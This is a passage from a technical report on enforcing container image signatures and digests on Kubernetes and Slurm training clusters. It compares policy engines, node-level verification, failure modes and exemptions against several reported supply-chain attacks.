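Replacing the tag with the digest in the second-to-last line ensures that the Pod uses the image that passed the check, even after a restart. Without the digest, the node looks up "v7" again when it downloads the image, and an intruder can move the tag between the check and the download. That gap may last a second or two on a web server, but a training Pod can wait hours for free GPUs. If a container later crashes and restarts within the same Pod, the node looks up the tag again under the pull policy "Always", but the API server does not repeat the admission check. A six-week job would therefore be exposed for its whole run.

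Replacing the tag with a digest does not by itself help if the intruder moved the tag before the researcher submitted the job. The engine would look up the malicious image's digest and write it into the description. The signature check in the same policy would catch the substitution.

### Policy engines for Kubernetes

Kyverno is an open-source policy engine whose rules are ordinary Kubernetes objects. According to Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy*, its current policy type for images checks signatures made with Cosign or Notation, checks attestations, and can replace tags with digests. Kyverno's older policy type replaced tags with digests by default, according to Kyverno.

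Kyverno does not use the registry login that the job supplies, so it cannot read signatures from a private registry like the example's unless an administrator stores a separate login in Kyverno's namespace. A policy can also use a pattern to specify which signers' identities it accepts. One pattern in Kyverno's field reference matches a build workflow in any GitHub repository, so a research team that copied it as its only test would accept an image that an attacker had signed from a newly created repository.

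Sigstore's policy-controller checks Cosign signatures and attestations and replaces tags with digests. According to Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller*, an image that matches several policies must pass all of them, but within one policy a signature from any listed signer is enough. If a team lists the pipeline's key and a reviewer's key in one policy, either can approve an image. To require both, the team needs two policies or an additional rule that counts the signatures. In January 2026, the tool could check attestations but not plain signatures in Cosign's newer storage format.

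Engines also differ in how they treat an image that no policy covers. Policy-controller rejects it by default, while Kubewarden accepts a Pod if none of its images match the signature policy. Kubewarden would therefore admit an unsigned image from Docker Hub under a rule requiring signatures on all images from "registry.lab.example", unless a separate rule blocked other registries.

Ratify is a verification tool that works alongside a policy engine. In AWS's *Validate container image signatures during deployment*, Gatekeeper, another policy engine, receives the request and calls Ratify to check the signatures. Microsoft's *Ratify container supply chain in Kubernetes* introduced Ratify as a framework that can combine checks of signatures, component lists and scan results. Ratify handles Notation signatures and, since version 1.2.0, has a built-in Cosign verifier that can limit a set of trusted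 keys to one registry, namespace or image. A lab could use this to trust NVIDIA's key only for NVIDIA's images.

Google's Binary Authorization is a commercial service for Google's own container platforms, including GKE, its managed Kubernetes. It relies on attestations, which Google Cloud defines as signed records of an image's registry path and digest. A build system can create them automatically, or a person can after a manual check. The service looks up attestations by digest, so Google Cloud's *Deploy containers (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* tells users to name images by digest. This also ensures that the image downloaded is the one that was checked, but the team has to put the digests into its job files itself.

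### Verification on the node

A node can also check images itself. Many Kubernetes nodes use containerd, a program that downloads images and runs containers. Before a download, containerd can pass the image's name and digest to verifier programs installed by an administrator. containerd's *Image Verification* specifies that every verifier containerd calls must approve the image. If a verifier takes too long or fails to start, the check fails. But if the verifier folder is missing or empty, containerd blocks nothing, so a node set up without the folder accepts every image.

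This check is fairly new for Kubernetes. The verifiers belong to containerd's transfer service, and Karp (2024), a Google engineer, noted that Kubernetes could not yet use them in containerd 2.0. Version 2.1 made the transfer service the default for Kubernetes image downloads, which Karp (2025) described as laying the groundwork for verifiers, with some limitations.

containerd's *CRI Plugin Config Guide* lists settings that make containerd return to its older download method and log a warning. They include certain ways of configuring a registry mirror and any value other than three for the number of simultaneous Kubernetes downloads. The older method does not go through the transfer service, so it would presumably skip the verifiers, although the guide does not state this. This could affect GPU clusters in particular, because an administrator might well change these settings to download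 17 GB images faster.

Some systems build signature checks into their own configuration. OKD, the community version of Red Hat's OpenShift, lets an administrator apply Sigstore signature policies to a registry, a repository or a single image. When several scopes in one policy match, only the most specific applies, according to OKD. A lax rule for one repository can therefore override a strict rule for the whole registry, which is not possible in Sigstore's policy-controller. Sidero Labs' *ImageVerificationConfig* documents a similar list of image patterns and expected signers in Talos Linux, an operating system for Kubernetes nodes.

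| Tool | Where it checks | Signatures | A limit to know about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyverno | Admission | Cosign, Notation | Needs its own login to a private registry |
| Sigstore policy-controller | Admission | Cosign | By default checks only namespaces that opt in |
| Ratify with Gatekeeper | Admission | Notation, Cosign | Requires two tools to work together |
| Binary Authorization | Admission, on Google's platforms | Google's attestations | On GKE, admits the image if the service fails |
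| containerd verifiers | Node, before a download | Whatever the installed program supports | Blocks nothing if the folder is empty |

A check on the node covers some workloads that bypass admission, but it runs only when the node downloads an image. A node that already has a malicious image can start it again without repeating the check. Admission applies to every new Pod, whether or not the node already has the image, so the two checks complement each other.

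### Audit mode, failures and exemptions

Most teams cannot start by refusing every unsigned image, because that would stop much of their work. Admission tools therefore have a mode that reports violations without blocking them. This mode is called "Audit" in Kyverno and "warn" in policy-controller, and Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization* has a dry run that logs the deployments it would have blocked. Teams can use the reports to find and fix the jobs that would break before they turn on enforcement. Until they do, unsigned images can still run on the cluster.

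Enforcement wastes GPU time when it rejects a legitimate job. Suppose a job reserves 64 GPUs overnight and the engine rejects its Pods at 7 p.m. because somebody forgot to sign the image. If nobody notices until 9 a.m. and no other job can use the reservation, the lab loses 64 × 14 = 896 GPU-hours.

Researchers usually submit a higher-level object, such as a Job, and Kubernetes creates the Pods from it later. If the policy engine checks only Pods, Kubernetes can accept the Job and then refuse its Pods. Sigstore's policy-controller checks the higher-level objects too, so researchers learn of a refusal when they submit the job rather than possibly hours later, when it leaves the queue.

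The policy engine can also break down. If the API server gets no answer from a webhook, the webhook's failure setting determines whether the server admits the Pod unchecked ("fails open") or refuses it ("fails closed").

GKE fails open with Binary Authorization, meaning that it admits images when the checking service is unavailable. Google Cloud's reason is that Kubernetes constantly creates replacement Pods, so blocking them during an outage could bring down a whole cluster even if nobody was deploying anything new. GKE logs each image it admits this way. In Google Cloud's on-premises product, the administrator can choose between failing open and failing closed.

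In September 2025, Google Cloud warned that exceeding the service's request quota would also make it fail open. Its example was somebody who tests whether the service blocks an image by deploying it repeatedly until it is admitted. An attacker could exhaust the quota this way on purpose, and a large job that starts thousands of Pods at once might do so by accident.

Failing closed can stop a cluster from recovering on its own. The policy engine normally runs in Pods on the cluster it protects. If those Pods all stop and the policy covers them too, the API server cannot create replacements, because no engine is running to approve them. Gatekeeper's documentation calls this "admission deadlock". Venafi describes a GKE outage involving a policy webhook, in which the policy engine stopped responding. The operators later added a check that restarts the engine when this happens. They also realised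 that requests to create or change objects had slowed as soon as they installed the webhook, which an alert could have revealed. That engine was not checking image signatures, but the same failure could affect one that does.

Styra's *Fail Open Mitigation* recommends failing open for webhooks that cover every kind of object, then looking for any policy violations that were admitted. Styra sells the monitoring product it recommends for this, but the advice is reasonable for a general-purpose webhook. A webhook that checks only new training Pods can fail closed at less risk, because the rest of the cluster keeps working during an outage. Failing closed disrupts large jobs the most. If a job runs on 32 nodes with eight GPUs each and one node fails while the policy engine is unavailable, the API server refuses the replacement Pod and the other 248 GPUs may have to wait.

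Exemptions for whole namespaces are another compromise. By default, policy-controller checks only namespaces that an administrator has given a certain label. A team can make it check every namespace that is not exempted, although Sigstore warns that this may cause problems in the namespaces that hold the cluster's system components. The change is still worth making on a research platform that creates a namespace for each new user, because otherwise every new user starts outside the policy. Exemptions also need protection, because anyone who can submit jobs to an exempt namespace, or change its label, can run any image.

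GKE also has an emergency override for single Pods. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* explains that a user adds one label to the Pod's description, and the Pod runs even if the policy forbids its image. This can save an expensive job during an incident. But an intruder who can create Pods can also add the label, so the control depends on somebody reading the log entry that the override creates.

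### What admission does not see

The engine checks an image's digest, signature and records before the container starts, but does not control what the container does once it is running. If a start-up script runs `pip install`, the image's signature does not cover the packages it fetches, nor does it cover datasets or pretrained models downloaded the same way. Blocking outside connections and providing an internal package mirror help reduce this risk.

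The engine can check the command that a Pod passes to its image, because the command is part of the request. But the image's signature does not cover the command, and a useful rule for it is hard to write. Requiring every Pod to use the image's own start command may work for a finished service, but researchers change their commands often, and notebooks are designed for running new code. The policy could at least forbid commands that download and run a program in one step, which would have blocked a crude version of the 2021 attack on Kubeflow.

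The kubelet on each node can start "static Pods" from files in a local folder without going through the API server, and the Kubernetes documentation lists them among the ways to bypass the API server's controls. According to Kubernetes' *Static Pods*, the kubelet tries to register a copy, called a mirror Pod, with the API server so that administrators can see it. If admission control rejects the copy, the original Pod keeps running on the node.

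An intruder needs write access to the static pod folder, which a malicious image can gain by taking over the host, for example through the flaws in NVIDIA's container toolkit. STIG Viewer's *The Kubernetes kubelet staticPodPath must not enable static pods* (2026) reproduces a US Defense Department rule that rates the risk as high and requires administrators to turn static pods off. GPU nodes normally don't need them, since they are mainly used to run the cluster's own control components. An intruder who controls a node can also start containers directly through the container runtime.

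The API server stores policies as objects, so an intruder with full administrator rights can delete them. Kubernetes' *KEP-5793* proposes loading some admission rules from files on the control machines, where nobody can change them through the API. The proposal does not support webhooks that refer to a service inside the cluster, and signature-checking engines usually connect this way. To benefit, a team would have to give its engine a separate fixed address.

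Admission also does not recheck Pods that are already running. If the team stops trusting a key on Tuesday, a job that started on Monday with an image signed by that key keeps running. Google's continuous validation, a preview feature, periodically checks running Pods against the policy, but it only writes log entries and does not stop the Pods.

### Slurm clusters with Enroot, Pyxis or Apptainer

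Many training clusters use Slurm instead of Kubernetes, and Slurm has no equivalent of an admission webhook for images. Neither Pyxis nor Enroot appears to have a built-in option to verify a Cosign or Notation signature. Enroot also converts the image into a compressed file whose hash differs from the manifest's, so nobody can later check the file against the registry's signature.

The team can verify the image before converting it. A staff account or a small automated job verifies the image by digest with Cosign, downloads it by the same digest, converts it, and puts the file in a shared folder that researchers can read but not change. Job scripts then use that file. This also protects jobs against a moved tag, because starting them does not involve a registry. The drawbacks are a second copy of each large image and a delay whenever somebody needs a new package.

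Apptainer, another container tool that is common on scientific clusters, does have its own signatures. It stores an image in a single file in a format called SIF, with the signature inside:

```console
apptainer sign trainer.sif
apptainer verify trainer.sif
```

By default, Apptainer does not require an image to be verified before it runs. An administrator can turn on its "execution control list", which limits the SIF files users may run by folder and signing key. The list covers only SIF files, so the administrator also has to forbid other formats, such as images unpacked into a plain folder.

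When Apptainer downloads a Docker-style image, it converts the layers into a new SIF file. The publisher's Cosign signature stays in the registry and does not cover the new file. Somebody has to verify the original image and then sign the SIF file, and users of that file have to trust the signer's key.

These checks are hard to enforce. Enroot and Apptainer can both run without administrator rights, so a user may be able to install a separate copy of Apptainer with the list switched off. Enforcement would also achieve less than on Kubernetes, because a Slurm user can usually run any program on the node without a container. A folder of verified images protects honest researchers from a tampered image, which is the main danger from an implant, but it will not stop an intruder who has a researcher's account.

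### Testing the controls against the reported cases

The table applies four controls to four reported cases and to the invented attack on "trainer:v7". A registry allowlist admits images only from listed registries or accounts. "Digest pinning" means the job names its image by digest. The last two columns assume a policy that refuses images not signed by a named publisher or by the team's own build system.

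| Case | Registry allowlist | Digest pinning | Publisher's signature | Own build system's signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubeflow miners, 2020 | Yes, if it leaves out unknown Docker Hub accounts | No, the attackers wrote the job description | Yes, no trusted publisher had signed the image | Yes, the image came from outside |
| Kubeflow miners, 2021 | Only if it leaves out the official TensorFlow images | No, for the same reason | No, the image was genuine | Only until the attackers pass the command to a signed image |
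| XZ backdoor in Debian images | No, the images were official | No, it would preserve the backdoor | No, the real publisher released them | No, the pipeline would build on the image and sign the result |
| Trivy, 2026 | No, the images came from Aqua's account | Yes, with a digest from before the attack | Probably not for 0.69.4, unclear for the later two | Yes, unless the team copies and signs new versions automatically |
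| Moved tag in the internal registry | No, the registry is on the list | Yes, with a digest from before the move | No, the base image's publisher does not sign "trainer" | Yes, unless the tag points to an older signed image |

Digest pinning works in the two cases where the victim's own jobs fetched a replaced image. In both Kubeflow cases, the useful fix was to close the dashboard to outsiders. A signature requirement would have blocked the image used in the 2020 case, but an intruder who can open a notebook from an approved image can download a miner from inside the notebook.

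None of the four controls stops the XZ images. They check where an image came from or whether it has changed, and Debian's images were genuine. After Freund discovered the backdoor, an ordinary vulnerability scan could find it, so a policy that also required a recent scan would have helped. Before the discovery, the scan would have come back clean and the policy would have admitted the images. Kyverno's documentation includes a sample policy that requires a signed scan record.

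The Trivy row applies only if the scanner ran as a container on a cluster with an admission policy. Many teams ran it on a hosted build service or as a GitHub action, where the training cluster's policy did not apply. In those cases, the attackers could steal the credentials needed for the attack in the last row. To prevent this chain of attacks, a lab has to apply the same rules to its build machines as to its GPU nodes, and at least pin the tools that handle its registry credentials.

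Against a moved tag, a policy requiring a signature from the team's own pipeline has an advantage over digest pinning because it applies to every job in the namespaces it covers. A digest protects only the jobs that use it, so one old script that names "trainer:v7" by tag can still fetch the malicious image.

### The build system as the new target

If the cluster accepts whatever the pipeline signs, an intruder who controls the pipeline can get a malicious image onto every node. A stolen registry password is no longer enough, so attackers target the signing identity instead. They have already exploited this weakness. In October 2026, in the second attack on LiteLLM that year, the company's real pipeline built and signed the malicious release.

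The usual response is to make the build system much harder to take over than a registry account. With an isolated builder, as in SLSA level 3, a malicious package can still get into the image being built, but it cannot sign other images or alter the build record. Separation of duties prevents the people who write training code from changing the build workflow, the signing set-up or the admission policy. Two-person review requires a second person to approve each change before the pipeline builds it.

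LiteLLM's October release required one engineer to start it and another to approve it, but the attacker had stolen tokens from two engineers. A second approval adds little if a program with a stolen token can give it. It protects better if the reviewer must confirm it on a physical security key or sign the image's digest with a key that the pipeline cannot access. If the reviewer signs the digest, the cluster can require that signature as well as the pipeline's, through two policies in Sigstore's policy-controller or a manual attestation in Binary Authorization.

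A reviewer who approves two new training images this way every day for a year may stop reading them. To reduce the number of reviews, a team can put the packages in an image that changes once a month and let jobs fetch the training script at start-up, which leaves 12 images a year to examine. However, the signature then no longer covers the script, and somebody with a stolen code token could change it, as in the scenario Hawkins described.

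Another option is to divide the cluster by what jobs can access. A namespace for experiments could accept images without a second signature but hold only public data and short-lived credentials, with no access to the internal registry's push account. Jobs that read private datasets or write final checkpoints would run in a namespace that requires both signatures. This keeps most daily work fast, but it depends on keeping the namespaces isolated from each other, including on the network and in shared storage.

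### How many clusters enforce these policies

There seems to be no public count of how many clusters, training or otherwise, refuse unsigned images. Researchers can scan the internet for open registries, but they cannot see a cluster's admission policy from outside. A policy engine's popularity does not show how many clusters refuse unsigned images either, since teams use the same engines for many other rules, such as memory limits.

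The available evidence is indirect, but it suggests that enforcement was rare, at least until recently. Hardly anyone signed or checked images with Docker Content Trust, although this evidence doesn't cover Cosign or Notation, and clusters that verify images may download them from somewhere other than Docker Hub. A cluster can require signatures only for images that have them, so a team that used many public images would have had to sign copies itself. Better evidence would come from asking administrators whether their policy refuses images or only reports them, which namespaces it exempts, and whether it fails open.
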